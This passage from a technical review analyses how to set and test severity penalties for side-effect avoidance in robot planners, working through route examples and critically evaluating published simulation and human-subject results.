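With a hard constraint, the planner minimises task cost among the policies whose penalty stays within a fixed limit. In the route example, a limit of 20 selects A, a limit of 15 selects B, and a limit of 0 selects C. A limit of 0 bans every harmful action, so the robot would take the clean route even if it were 180 steps long.

If harm is unavoidable, a tight constraint leaves the robot without a plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the robot first looks for a plan that alters nothing its user might want left alone. If it finds none, it asks the user what it may alter, and it stops working if side effects are unavoidable. Stopping is reasonable when the robot might damage something irreplaceable, but not when it might leave dirt on a rug it has to cross.

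At least one plan always stays within the slack, because the fastest policy qualifies. Miura and colleagues prove that their kind of lexicographic problem has an optimal policy that reaches the goal if some policy reaches it with certainty and failing to reach it has an infinite task cost.

Slack also adapts to changes in the surroundings better than a fixed time limit. An owner who allows 13 steps gets the same plan today as one who allows a slack of 3. If moving a table then lengthens the shortest route to 14 steps, the fixed limit rules out every route, while the slack allows up to 17 steps. Miura and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to say how much delay they would accept than to set a fixed limit beforehand.

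Some harms need different treatment, because a planner with a finite penalty will always accept them at a low enough probability. If injuring someone has a penalty of 10,000 and each step has a penalty of 1, a weighted planner will accept any injury risk below 1 in 2,000 to save five steps. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) analyse preferences in which one outcome is so bad that no gain elsewhere justifies any added chance of it. They show that a single number cannot represent such preferences, but that two numbers compared in order can under certain assumptions. The planner then puts avoiding the unsafe outcome before the task, whereas the side-effect method puts the task first.

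This ordering is demanding too, since taken literally it would send a robot on a thousand-step detour to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion. A designer could instead disable actions whose estimated injury risk exceeds a stated limit, and plan with slack among the remaining actions. The severity labels would then cover only the dirt, scratches and breakages for which the owner would accept a trade-off.

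## Choosing the penalty number for each severity level

The route examples in the last section used penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. The labels do not determine these numbers, because they only rank the effects. The scales 0, 5, 10 and 0, 1, 100 both preserve that ranking, but they can lead to different plans. To compare routes, the penalties must also specify how much worse a severe effect is than a mild one. If the planner adds the penalty to the number of steps, they must also specify how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a mild effect.

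### The published numbers

Saisubramanian and colleagues set the penalties by hand at 0, 5 and 10 in 2022, and Anand and Saisubramanian used the same scale in 2026. In their 2024 workshop paper, Anand and Saisubramanian gave the penalties as 1, 5 and 10, although they also wrote that the harmless cases in their test problems create no side effect.

Unacceptable actions of unknown severity get the maximum, 10, in both the 2022 and the 2026 method.

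The plan depends only on the weight multiplied by the penalty. A weight of 5 on penalties of 0, 1 and 2 gives exactly the same plans as a weight of 1 on penalties of 0, 5 and 10. Choosing the penalties therefore also sets how heavily side effects count against the task, even when the task and the penalty have equal weights.

### What 0, 5, 10 means in a weighted sum

Suppose the planner picks the route with the lowest total, where each step adds 1, a mild side effect adds 5, and a severe one adds 10. A route of n steps with one mild effect totals n + 5, and a clean route with d extra steps totals n + d, so the planner takes the clean route if d is less than 5. A mild effect is therefore equivalent to a detour of five steps, and a severe one to a detour of ten. If a step takes two seconds, a mild effect such as a mark on the rug is equivalent to ten seconds of delay.

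The penalty numbers can change which of three routes a planner prefers. Route A takes 10 steps and has two severe side effects, route B takes 12 steps and has three mild ones, and route C takes 18 steps and has none.

| Penalties (none, mild, severe) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 14 | 15 | 18 | A |
| 0, 1, 4 | 18 | 15 | 18 | B |
| 0, 5, 10 | 30 | 27 | 18 | C |

If m is the mild penalty and v the severe one, plan A totals 10 + 2v, plan B totals 12 + 3m, and plan C totals 18. The lowest total wins, so C beats B when m is above 2 and beats A when v is above 4, while B beats A when v is above 1.5m + 1. The scale 0, 1, 4 therefore selects B. Multiplying the scale 0, 5, 10 by a weight can't select B, because v is always twice m, and B then beats A only when m is above 2 and beats C only when m is below 2.

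The penalty scale hardly matters in some of the published test problems. A slow move costs the simulated car only one unit more than a fast one, so any mild penalty above 1 makes it slow down at puddles. The scale matters more when avoiding damage takes a long detour. In the workshop version of the vase problem with unavoidable damage, a planner that ignored side effects had an average task cost of 36.0, while one given the true penalties averaged 53.1, or 47% more. The 15% slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues used for unavoidable harm would have allowed only about 5 extra units.

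A penalty of 5 is worth exactly five steps only if moves always succeed and the planner does not discount. If a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, crossing four extra cells takes five steps on average, so the penalty is worth a detour of four cells.

Discounting has the opposite effect. Suppose γ is 0.95, the short route takes ten steps, and its first step causes a mild effect. The extra steps of a detour come at the end of the trip, so they count for less than the harm at the start. With a penalty of 5, the planner will now accept up to ten extra steps, and with a penalty of 10, up to 35. Even an endless detour adds only 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or about 12.0, so a penalty above 12 makes the planner accept a detour of any length.

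### With slack, only the ratio counts

A lexicographic planner never adds the penalty to the task cost, so multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which route it picks. With a slack of 3, routes A and B qualify. Route A has two severe effects and route B has three mild ones, so the planner picks B if the severe penalty is more than 1.5 times the mild penalty. The scales 0, 1, 2 and 0, 500, 1,000 both lead it to pick B. With 0, 5, 7, the penalties are 14 for A and 15 for B, so it picks A and the robot makes two severe marks.

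With a ratio of 2, the planner accepts one severe effect to avoid three mild ones. On the published scale, the robot arm would therefore hit one glass bowl to avoid hitting three cardboard boxes, which few owners would want. The ratio looks more reasonable in the navigation problem, where driving over wet grass counts as twice as bad as driving over dry grass.

### Why "none" has to be 0

Suppose the clean route takes 26 steps and the owner allows a slack of 16, so that all three routes qualify. On the workshop scale of 1, 5, 10, the penalties are:

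- Route A: 2 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 28
- Route B: 3 × 5 + 9 × 1 = 24
- Route C: 26 × 1 = 26

The planner picks B and makes three mild marks, although the owner has allowed enough time for the clean route. With "none" at 0, the penalties for A, B and C are 20, 15 and 0, and the planner picks C. Penalizing harmless steps makes the side-effect objective measure the length of the trip, which the task objective already measures.

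Adding a constant to every step can change which route the planner chooses, because routes with more steps receive a larger total. Here it adds 10 to route A and 26 to route C. In standard utility theory, as Shakerinava and colleagues explain, adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves every choice unchanged. That rule applies to the utilities of complete outcomes, not to amounts added at each step. For sequences of events, they fix the utility of an empty sequence at 0, which leaves only the scale to choose.

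The workshop planner used a weighted sum, so a penalty of 1 on every harmless step doubles the step cost from 1 to 2. The scale 1, 5, 10 with a step cost of 1 gives the same plans as 0, 4, 9 with a step cost of 2, or 0, 2, 4.5 with a step cost of 1. If the program used the scale as printed, the planner would take a detour of up to two steps to avoid a mild effect, instead of five. With the original 18-step route C, the totals would be 38, 36 and 36. The route with three mild marks would tie with the clean route, and the planner could have chosen either.

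### Adding up repeated harms

Both kinds of planner add up the penalties along a route, so twenty mild effects count as much as ten severe ones. Adding makes sense for a lawn if each cell the robot crosses is a separate patch of damaged grass. For a rug, the sum may be too high, because cleaning three streaks may cost the same as cleaning one. The penalty for route B should then be 5 instead of 15. The sum can also be too low. Grass may recover from one crossing but not from thirty, yet the planner counts the thirtieth crossing the same as the first.

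The right penalties also depend on the size of the grid cells. If a team halves the width of the cells, a rug crossing of three cells becomes six, so its penalty doubles. A detour also takes twice as many steps, so the trade-off between the rug and the delay stays the same. But a vase still breaks only once, so its penalty of 10 now equals that of ten half-length steps, or five of the old ones. The team therefore has to double the penalties for one-off events, or halve the penalties for each step and each rug cell.

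Another option is to count only the worst harm in each group of related harms. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) does this in a very different setting, where a language model learns to interview simulated psychiatric patients and loses points through hand-set penalties. The penalty is 3.0 for a treatment that the patient's condition rules out, 2.0 for invented facts and 1.5 for underrating the urgency of a case. The paper divides eight such failures into two groups and adds together the largest penalty from each. It does not sum the penalties within a group because failures often occur together, and a sum would count the same mistake twice. A perfect clinical score is worth 3, so one unsafe treatment cancels it.

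If the planner used only the maximum penalty on each of the three routes, the penalties would be 10, 5 and 0. The weighted totals would be 20, 17 and 18, and the robot would take route B. But after the first mild mark, further mild marks would add no penalty, so the robot could push the box across the whole rug. The planner would also have to track the worst harm so far, which triples the number of states. For a house, it might be better to take the maximum for each object and add these maximums together, so that a second streak adds to the penalty only if it is on another rug.

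### A separate priority for severe harm

Some owners may consider one broken heirloom worse than any number of dented boxes. No finite ratio of penalties can represent that preference, but a separate objective for severe effects can. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a lexicographic model that allows any number of ordered objectives, with a slack for each except the last. A planner could put the task first, then the number of severe effects, then the number of mild ones. With a slack of 3, it would choose route B, which has no severe effects. This design needs no penalty numbers because the order of the labels is enough.

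The disadvantage is that the robot would make fifty mild marks to avoid one severe one. The design is also sensitive to small errors. If the learned model gives one route a 1% higher chance of a severe effect than another, the planner will choose the other route, however much more mild harm it causes.

Utility theory offers a test of whether an owner needs a separate priority for severe harm or can use an ordinary penalty. One of its standard assumptions, continuity, implies that if someone prefers no harm to mild harm and mild harm to severe harm, they find some chance of severe harm (and otherwise no harm) exactly as bad as certain mild harm. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, that chance is one half. An owner who would accept at most a 1% chance of a broken bowl to avoid a certain dent in a box has a severe-to-mild penalty ratio of 100, which ordinary penalties can represent. An owner who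 would refuse any chance, however small, violates continuity and needs the separate priority. Some people who answer "never" may not mean it literally, since anyone who lets a robot move around near a glass bowl has already accepted some risk.

### Actions with unknown severity

If every harmful square gets the same penalty f, the planner chooses A, with two severe marks, over B, with three mild ones, as it did under strict approval in the last section. Lowering f from 10 to 7 would not change this, because 2f is less than 3f for any positive f.

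The penalty filled in for harms of unknown severity does matter when other harms have a known severity. Suppose people have annotated some of the harmful actions and one in five of these is severe. With penalties of 10 for severe harms and 5 for mild ones, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. If the program fills in 10, the robot will take up to four extra steps to cause a known mild harm instead of one of unknown severity. If it fills in 6, the robot won't take even one extra step. The average seems a better default when people have annotated enough actions to estimate it, unless missing a severe harm would be very bad. If some of the filled-in labels belong to harmless actions, as happens with plain corrections, the average should include those as zeros.

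Labeling harms of unknown severity as "severe" also gives them whatever penalty the team sets for severe harms. If a team raises that penalty from 10 to 900 to protect a glass bowl, every action labeled "severe" by default also gets 900. One correction in a doorway that doesn't state a severity could then make the robot avoid three harmless moves almost regardless of the alternatives. It is safer to store "unacceptable, severity unknown" as a separate label with its own penalty.

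### Asking the owner

Owners can hardly set an exact penalty for every action, but a three-level scale needs only two numbers, and they can give both in familiar terms.

The first number to choose is how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. The team could ask whether the owner would rather lose one glass bowl or have three dented boxes, then raise the number of boxes until the answer changes. If the owner would accept six dented boxes to save the bowl but not ten, the ratio is between 6 and 10. A lexicographic planner needs no other number, because the slack already limits the delay.

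For a weighted planner, the team also has to decide how long a detour is worth making. They could ask how much longer a trip may take to avoid one dented box. If the answer is eight seconds and each step takes two seconds, the mild penalty is 4 and the severe penalty is six to ten times that, or between 24 and 40.

The team can then check the answers for consistency by asking how long a detour the bowl is worth. One minute, or 30 steps, would be consistent. Ten seconds would give a severe penalty of 5, which contradicts the first answer, so one of the questions was probably unclear. Owners may also confuse the value of one avoided mark with the longest delay they would tolerate on a whole trip. That limit is the slack, and it needs a separate question.

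### Computing penalties from the length of a detour

A team can also calculate how large the penalties must be to guarantee a certain order of priorities. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) do this in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* for agents that have to reach a goal without entering undesirable regions. Each penalty is the one below it multiplied by C_p. If the penalty for a step is 1, the penalty is C_p for entering a bad region and C_p² for entering one of the worst regions. When moves always succeed, they interpret C_p as the number of steps the agent may detour to avoid a bad region.

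The guarantee requires C_p to be at least the length of the longest trip the agent might need to make when it takes the shortest suitable route. A clean route then has a total cost of at most C_p, which is no more than the cost of entering a single bad region, so the agent takes a clean route whenever there is one. The same reasoning applies one level up, since a trip entirely through bad regions has a total cost of at most C_p × C_p, which is no more than the cost of entering one of the worst regions.

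In a building where no trip needs more than 30 steps, this gives penalties of 0, 30 and 900. The totals for the three routes are 1,810, 102 and 18. An ordinary weighted planner with these numbers behaves much like one with a separate priority for severe harm. But it would also make a 29-step detour to avoid one mild mark, which an owner may not want. An owner who thinks avoiding a mild mark is worth 4 steps could set the mild penalty to 4 and make only the severe penalty large enough to outweigh everything else on a trip. The mild marks on a trip add up to at most 30 × 4 = 120, and the extra steps to at most 29, so a severe penalty of 150 is enough.

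Large penalties have drawbacks. Leahy and colleagues found that their agents had more trouble learning a stable policy with the penalties. They therefore trained the agents to reach the goals first and added the penalties afterwards, and they note that smaller values often work in practice. The side-effect planners compute their plans from a model, so they do not face this training problem, but large penalties magnify errors in the predicted severities. Suppose a forest gives every harmless move a 2% chance of being severe, and the planner uses expected penalties. On the 0, 5, 10 scale this adds 0.2 per harmless move, and route C still wins easily. On the 0, 30, 900 scale it adds 18 per harmless move. Route C then totals 18 + 18 × 18 = 342 and route B totals 12 + 3 × 30 + 9 × 18 = 264, so the planner picks B and the robot makes three marks that it would have avoided on route C.

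### Learning the values from ratings

People can also rate whole trips and leave a program to find numbers that fit. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduce a method of this kind called R4. A person watches a robot's behaviour and gives it a rating, such as 0 for bad, 1 for neutral or 2 for good. The program then repeats these steps:

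1. Pick one rated trip from each rating class.
2. Add up the rewards that the current model predicts along each trip.
3. Rank the trips by these totals, with the lowest ranked 0.
4. Compute the average squared difference between the ranks and the person's ratings.
5. Adjust the model to reduce it.

(The program uses approximate ranks that change smoothly with the totals, because an ordinary ranking changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction to move in.)

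Suppose an owner rates route A as 0, B as 1 and C as 2. With penalties of 0, 1 and 2, the total rewards are −14, −15 and −18, so the ranks are 2, 1 and 0. The error is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, the total rewards are −30, −27 and −18, so the ranks match the ratings and the error is 0. Penalties of 0, 50 and 100 also give an error of 0.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes, the reward functions with the least error are exactly those that put the trips in the rated order, and that no method can narrow this set further without extra assumptions. An earlier method pulls the predicted total reward for each trip towards the middle of a fixed interval for its rating, and they show that this can exclude the person's true reward function. Spacing the penalties evenly at 0, 5 and 10 is a similar assumption.

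Ratings of whole trips are still more informative than labels on single actions, because each rating reflects how the owner weighs harm against delay. The owner's three ratings imply that m is above 2 and v is above 1.5m + 1. If the same owner rated a 26-step clean route below B, then 12 + 3m would be less than 26, so m would be below about 4.7. Each further rating narrows the range, and the team can stop when all the remaining values give the same plans.

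Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Participants chose their own number of rating levels, which ranged from 4 to 12, and some used a level for only one trip. Agents trained on the R4 rewards learned faster and ended with higher scores than those trained with the earlier method. Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

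The study suggests that people find trips easy to rate, but it included only eight people, and the tasks were about moving well, with no damage to avoid. R4 learns the whole reward function, so using it would replace the tested task reward that the side-effect method is meant to preserve. For a three-level scale, a team could leave the step cost unchanged and use the ratings only to narrow down m and v.

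### Testing whether the numbers matter

However a team chooses its numbers, it should check how much the plans depend on them. Saisubramanian and colleagues did this for the slack, which they varied from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. The same can be done for the penalties:

1. Collect a set of realistic trips, including some where every route does damage.
2. List the plausible scales, with "none" at 0. For example, a mild effect might be worth 1, 3 or 5 steps, and a severe one 1.5, 2, 5 or 10 times as much.
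3. Replan every trip with each scale. A classifier's predictions can stay as they are, but a regression forest needs retraining whenever the ratio changes.
4. For each plan, record the steps, the mild effects and the severe effects. Total penalties on different scales are not comparable.
5. Find the scales at which the plan changes.

In each cell of the table, the first letter is the route chosen by weighted sum when all three routes are open, and the second is the route chosen when route C is blocked.

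| Mild penalty | Severe = 1.5 × mild | Severe = 2 × mild | Severe = 5 × mild | Severe = 10 × mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| 3 | C, A | C, B | C, B | C, B |
| 5 | C, A | C, B | C, B | C, B |

If the owner thinks a mild mark is worth at least three steps and a severe one is at least twice as bad, the exact numbers don't matter here. The team would need to ask more questions only if the owner's answers fell near the top row or left-hand column.

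The gap between the best plan and the next best shows how easily a different penalty could change the chosen plan. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, route C wins by 9, and the mild penalty would have to fall below 2 for route B to win. If C took 26 steps, it would win by only 1, and lowering the mild penalty to 4.6 would be enough to change the plan.

The team should also repeat the test once with a different penalty for actions of unknown severity, and once with very small predicted penalties set to 0. If either change alters the plan, the plan probably depends on actions that nobody has labeled, and asking people about those actions will help more than adjusting the scale. If the plan changes only when the scale does, the team can show the owner the competing routes, with the length and damage of each, and ask which one the robot should take.

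## Testing whether the new plan causes less harm

To find out whether the new plan causes less harm, a team has to let the robot carry it out, in the real setting or in a simulator that includes the side effects, and count the damage. The planner can't detect the model's mistakes because it evaluates the plan using the learned penalty. If the model wrongly labels a harmful shortcut as harmless, the planner will use the shortcut and predict no damage. Classifier scores such as F1 can't replace the test either, since AFS scored 0 on severe labels in one box problem and its plans still did no damage.

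### What to count

For each trip, the team should record whether the robot finished its task, the task cost, the number of mild side effects and the number of severe ones. The published results are mostly average penalties, which combine the two counts. With penalties of 5 for mild and 10 for severe, a total of 20 could mean two severe effects, four mild ones, or one severe and two mild.

Suppose a robot switches from route A, which has two severe side effects, to route B, which has three mild ones. If each severe effect has a penalty of 10 and each mild one has a penalty of 5, the total falls from 20 to 15, or by 25%. An owner who worries about broken glass would call the new plan a complete success because the severe effects are gone. An owner who has to clean up every mark might prefer the old plan because it left two marks instead of three. The size of the improvement also depends on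 the scale. If a severe effect had a penalty of 50, the total would fall from 100 to 15, or by 85%.

The team also needs enough trips to catch rare harm. If a robot breaks a bowl on one trip in 50, a test of 100 trips has a 13% chance of including no breakage. As a rule of thumb, when n trips contain no severe effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 3% after 100 trips.

### Comparing with no knowledge and perfect knowledge

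A penalty of 15 means little without something to compare it with. The published experiments use two reference agents. One learned nothing and follows its primary policy, which gives a rough upper bound on the penalty. The other, which the papers call the oracle, knows every side effect and gives a rough lower bound. A team can express the result as the share of the gap that the labels closed:

g = (P_none − P_learned) / (P_none − P_perfect)

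Here P_none, P_learned and P_perfect are the average penalties of the agent that learned nothing, the agent that learned from labels and the agent with perfect knowledge. With penalties of 20, 15 and 0, g is 0.25.

Both reference agents need the same slack as the robot. If the owner allows only three extra steps, even an agent with perfect knowledge would choose route B, so g would be 1. The owner's limit on delay would then cause the three mild marks, and collecting more labels would not remove them.

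Neither bound is strict, because a robot can do more harm than an agent that learned nothing, or less than the oracle. A false "severe" label on a clean route can push the robot onto a route that does real damage. In the 2022 experiments, when harm was unavoidable, the oracle chose the least harmful action in each state, and a series of such choices can add up to more harm than one bad step followed by a clean path. The 2026 oracle presumably minimises task cost plus penalty, so it accepts a mild effect when avoiding it would take more than five extra steps. An overcautious robot could get a lower penalty by taking those detours. For a planner that uses a weighted sum, it is better to compare the total of task cost and true penalty, because no agent can have a lower average total than the oracle.

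### The 2022 grid experiments

In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues reported that their method reduced side effects in three simulated problems. Their fuller 2022 account covers two, pushing a box and driving past puddles. Each had five maps of 15 by 15 cells. The box maps differed in where the box started and where the harmful surfaces lay, and the driving maps differed in the start, the goal, the puddles and the pedestrians. The researchers averaged each result over 100 trials and gave the robot up to 7,000 queries.

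A box map has 225 cells, each of which the robot can enter with or without the box, so with four moves there are 1,800 state-action pairs. A driving map has about 3,600. At the largest budget, 7,000 different queries would cover every pair, unless the program also counted combinations that do not occur on the map. The results for small budgets are therefore more informative about how well the method extends labels to new states.

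The researchers also made box maps where every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface, and set the slack on those maps to 15% of the task cost. They could not make harm unavoidable in the driving problem, because the car can always slow down.

| Source of the labels | Harm avoidable | Harm unavoidable (box problem only) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random pairs | Much less harm after 500 queries | Similar |
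| Strict approval | Much less harm after 500 queries | Worse than when harm was avoidable |
| Lenient approval | Mild harm remained | Similar |
| Corrections | Needed the fewest samples | Similar |
| Demonstration mismatch | Extra demonstrations did not always help | Matched the other formats |
| Exploration by the robot | Learned in a reasonable number of episodes | Matched exact penalties |

The results for strict and lenient approval match the route example from the section on replanning, in which strict approval led to two severe marks instead of three mild ones. The researchers plotted only the total penalty, so it isn't clear whether the extra harm under strict approval consisted of severe marks. Demonstrations may have done better when harm was unavoidable because the person had to pass through some harmful places, so the data included more of them.

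The researchers also compared their method with the deviation penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, which subtracts β times the distance from a baseline state. The original penalty relies on assumptions that did not hold in their setting, so they modified it and measured the deviation with a side-effect model learned from random queries. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. This version did poorly at every budget, but with a perfect side-effect model it did much better and sometimes came close to the oracle. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about adding an imperfect penalty to the task reward, and only weak evidence about methods that need no labels.

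In another test, the researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the value their algorithm calculated, using 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 episodes for exploration. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack rose, while the task cost changed only slightly. Any slack below 100% must leave some harm, because the algorithm calculates the smallest slack that avoids every side effect. In the route example, the calculated slack is 8. At 40%, the robot can take up to 3.2 extra steps and takes route B, with its three mild marks, and it keeps doing so until the slack reaches 8. Averages over several maps smooth out such jumps, so an owner should check the results for their own rooms before setting the slack.

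The 2022 paper also compares learning from feedback with rearranging the room. In the box problem, a person who had seen at most five of the robot's trips could choose a change, such as covering the rug, that prevented all the avoidable side effects. A robot that had received 500 approvals or disapprovals could not avoid them. The setup favoured rearranging, because the robot had no slack to go around the rug and its state did not include the rug's location.

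### The 2026 simulations

Anand and colleagues tested AFS on three simulated problems. In one, a robot crosses a city map with grass and puddles, and in another it crosses a room with vases. Harm is unavoidable in both. In the third, the robot pushes a box and can prevent all harm by wrapping it first, which takes one step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Besides the two reference agents, there were four competitors:

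- Reward inference (RI), a method that Ghosal and colleagues published in 2023, which estimates how reliably the person answers and picks the format that should then be most informative.
- A program that always uses the format that takes the person the least effort.
- A program that always uses the format the person is most likely to answer.
- AFS with randomly chosen states.

AFS matched or outperformed all four at budgets from 400 to 2,500, and its penalties were close to the oracle's. RI caused more harm, especially where harm was unavoidable. Anand and colleagues attribute this to a reward function that does not fully capture the penalties for mild and severe effects.

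The lower penalties came with longer trips. The table shows the average task cost at a budget of 400, with standard errors.

| Problem | Learned nothing | RI | AFS | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City map | 36.1 ± 1.4 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 64.8 ± 2.3 | 51.4 ± 2.7 |
| Vases | 36.0 ± 2.9 | 37.4 ± 1.0 | 52.7 ± 7.9 | 54.5 ± 6.7 |
| Box | 39.8 ± 5.4 | 42.2 ± 2.4 | 48.3 ± 4.4 | 44.6 ± 10.0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that AFS reduces harm "without affecting the task performance substantially". That is hard to accept for the city map, where the AFS robot's task cost was 79% higher than that of the robot that learned nothing and 26% higher than the oracle's. A slack of 15% would have limited the cost to about 41.5. The cost may be higher because the classifier labelled some mild effects as severe, which would make the robot take detours of up to ten steps around a patch of dry grass that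 is worth only five. In the other two problems the standard errors are large, and the differences between AFS and the oracle could easily be due to chance.

The task costs for AFS also changed between versions of the work. Anand and Saisubramanian's 2024 preprint gives the same figures for the other three agents, although the table's column headings are jumbled. It lists AFS at 49.18 on the city map, slightly lower than the oracle, and at 63.0 with the vases, higher than the oracle. The published result is the reverse. The method also changed between versions, including its starting labels, which may explain the difference. The task costs from one version are therefore not a reliable guide to the task cost of AFS in a new problem.

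The preprint also tests each format on its own. Corrections reduced harm with the fewest queries in every problem, as they had in 2022. Approval and ranking were weaker alone but improved considerably when combined with corrections.

In the published version, Anand and colleagues judged the early-stopping rule by the harm the robots did, which is better evidence than agreement with the record. Robots that stopped asking early had about the same average penalty as those that used the whole budget of 400. But each problem has only a handful of feature combinations, so a home with dozens of relevant features would be a harder test.

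### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested AFS with people. In an early pilot, 12 people gave feedback to a simulated robot on a grid. They reported that the questions from AFS were intelligent and came in the states that mattered, and that the robot improved. Ten other people then tried the task with the physical arm. In response to their comments, the researchers simplified the survey and added examples of safe and harmful movements.

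The main study had 30 participants aged 18 to 72, recruited through university mailing lists and public forums. The arm had to put a plush toy and a rigid white box into their bins without hitting the objects on the table. Hitting a fragile object with the box counted as severe. Hitting a fragile object with the toy, or a sturdy object with the box, counted as mild. Participants answered approval and ranking questions about simulated clips shown on a screen, and gave corrections and demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. A session took about an hour.

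Every participant trained the robot in four conditions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice and fatigue would affect each condition equally. The conditions were RI, AFS with random states, AFS with demonstrations as the only format, and full AFS. After each one, the robot carried out what it had learned while the participant watched, and the participant then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers expected three results:

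- H1: full AFS would lead to fewer side effects than the other conditions.
- H2: it would perform at least as well with a lower workload.
- H3: participants would find it more trustworthy, more competent and closer to their expectations.

The table gives means and standard errors. Workload is on a scale from 1 to 7 and competence on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Condition | Penalty | Workload | Competence |
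|---|---|---|---|
| Full AFS | 3.83 ± 1.21 | 2.34 ± 0.12 | 7.04 ± 0.32 |
| RI | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 2.64 ± 0.19 | 6.68 ± 0.32 |
| AFS, demonstrations only | 10.50 ± 0.37 | 2.56 ± 0.19 | 5.88 ± 0.30 |
| AFS, random states | 11.55 ± 1.57 | 2.26 ± 0.15 | 5.88 ± 0.32 |

On H1, full AFS outperformed its two reduced versions by 6.7 and 7.7, several times the standard errors. This supports choosing both the states and the format adaptively.

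The comparison with RI is much weaker. The standard error of 0.00 implies that every robot trained with RI ended with the same penalty, whatever its participant answered. On the 0, 5, 10 scale, that would be one mild collision each. Full AFS was better by 1.17, slightly less than its standard error of 1.21. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time. Anand and colleagues state that the results confirm H1 but report no significance test for the penalties. With this much variation, a study would need about 250 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.17.

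Penalties under full AFS also varied widely between participants. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 6.6, which is larger than the mean. Since penalties can't be negative, at least one robot must have had a penalty above 10, more than twice the RI figure. Anand and colleagues recorded how often side effects occurred and how severe they were, but they report only the average penalty. A mean of 3.83 over 30 people is a total of about 115. On the same scale, that could be 23 mild collisions, or 11 severe ones and one mild, a difference that would matter to someone who owns glass bowls.

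For H2, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the same people's scores differ between conditions, showed a significant effect on workload (F(3,87) = 3.73, p = 0.014), but the conditions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. The only two conditions that Anand and colleagues report as significantly different are AFS with random states, which had the lowest average workload, and RI (p = 0.033). Full AFS also had a lower average than RI, but the data do not establish that it was less work.

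The evidence for H3 is mixed. Participants rated full AFS as significantly more competent than its two reduced versions (p = 0.002 for random states and p < 0.001 for demonstrations only), but about as competent as RI. Their trust that the robot would act safely rose after AFS training, although the researchers report no significance test for this. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AFS an average of 3.14 for asking about states they considered important and 3.79 for using formats they preferred, and neither score differed significantly from those of the other conditions. Anand and colleagues interpret these scores as showing that participants found the questions relevant, but both are below the midpoint of 4, so participants seem to have been neutral at best.

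### The same rule for labels and scores

In the simulations, the researchers' severity rule determines both the simulated person's answers and the robot's penalty in the test. For example, if the rule classifies driving over wet grass as severe, the person marks it as severe and a robot that does it loses 10 points. The classifier also gets exactly the features that the rule uses. These tests can show whether the method recovers a known rule from a limited number of answers and plans well with it, but not whether the rule matches what people care about. If owners also minded scratches on a wooden floor but the rule omitted them, no simulated person would report them and no score would include them.

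The arm study only partly avoids this problem. Real people gave the answers, but the researchers' rule determined the scores, and the examples of safe and harmful movements probably taught participants that rule. A participant who thought that a plush toy couldn't hurt a vase might have approved the movement, and the robot would have lost points for following that judgment.

Saisubramanian and colleagues and Anand and colleagues also assumed accurate answers, and both teams list errors in human feedback as future work. A team can easily test the effect of errors by making the simulated person wrong in 5%, 10% or 20% of answers and measuring how quickly harm increases. The test should include consistent errors as well as random ones. Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but if a person never notices scratches, another 500 answers will contain the same mistake.

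The arm study, the only experiment with real people and a physical robot, did not test severity labels, because participants did not report how severe a side effect was in any of its four formats. Full AFS outperformed its reduced versions there because of how it chose states and formats.

A direct test would train one robot with plain approval and another with annotated approval, using the same number of questions, on a table where every route hits something. Both robots would then work on a new arrangement of objects, because the 2022 and 2026 papers describe no test in which a robot learned in one layout and worked in another. People who had not given the labels and did not know which robot was which would watch recordings and mark any damage they minded, including kinds the researchers had not listed. If annotation works as intended, the second robot should cause fewer severe effects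 and possibly more mild ones. Mild and severe effects should be counted separately, because the difference might disappear in a summed penalty.

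## Finding and fixing labels that the state features cannot explain

A learned penalty can depend only on what the features record. If the features don't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, a robot can receive accurate labels and still plan a damaging route. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in 2022 by removing features from their two simulated problems.

### The missing-feature experiment

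In the box problem, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type, so the learning program knew only whether the robot was pushing the box. In the driving problem, they removed the puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed. These omissions are realistic because none of the removed features matters for the assigned task. The robots became worse at avoiding side effects in both problems. The researchers discuss the result for all forms of feedback together, and a small calculation shows why the choice of feedback format could hardly help.

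Suppose 70% of pushes are harmless, 20% are mild and 10% are severe. With "pushing" as the only feature, all pushes fall into one group, and a regression forest predicts the group's average penalty.

| Format | Predicted penalty for every push |
|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |
| Strict approval | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Lenient approval | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Corrections (ten pushes, three of them interrupted) | 90 / 19 ≈ 4.7 |
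| Demonstration mismatch (14 pushes, four of them mismatched) | 40 / 14 ≈ 2.9 |

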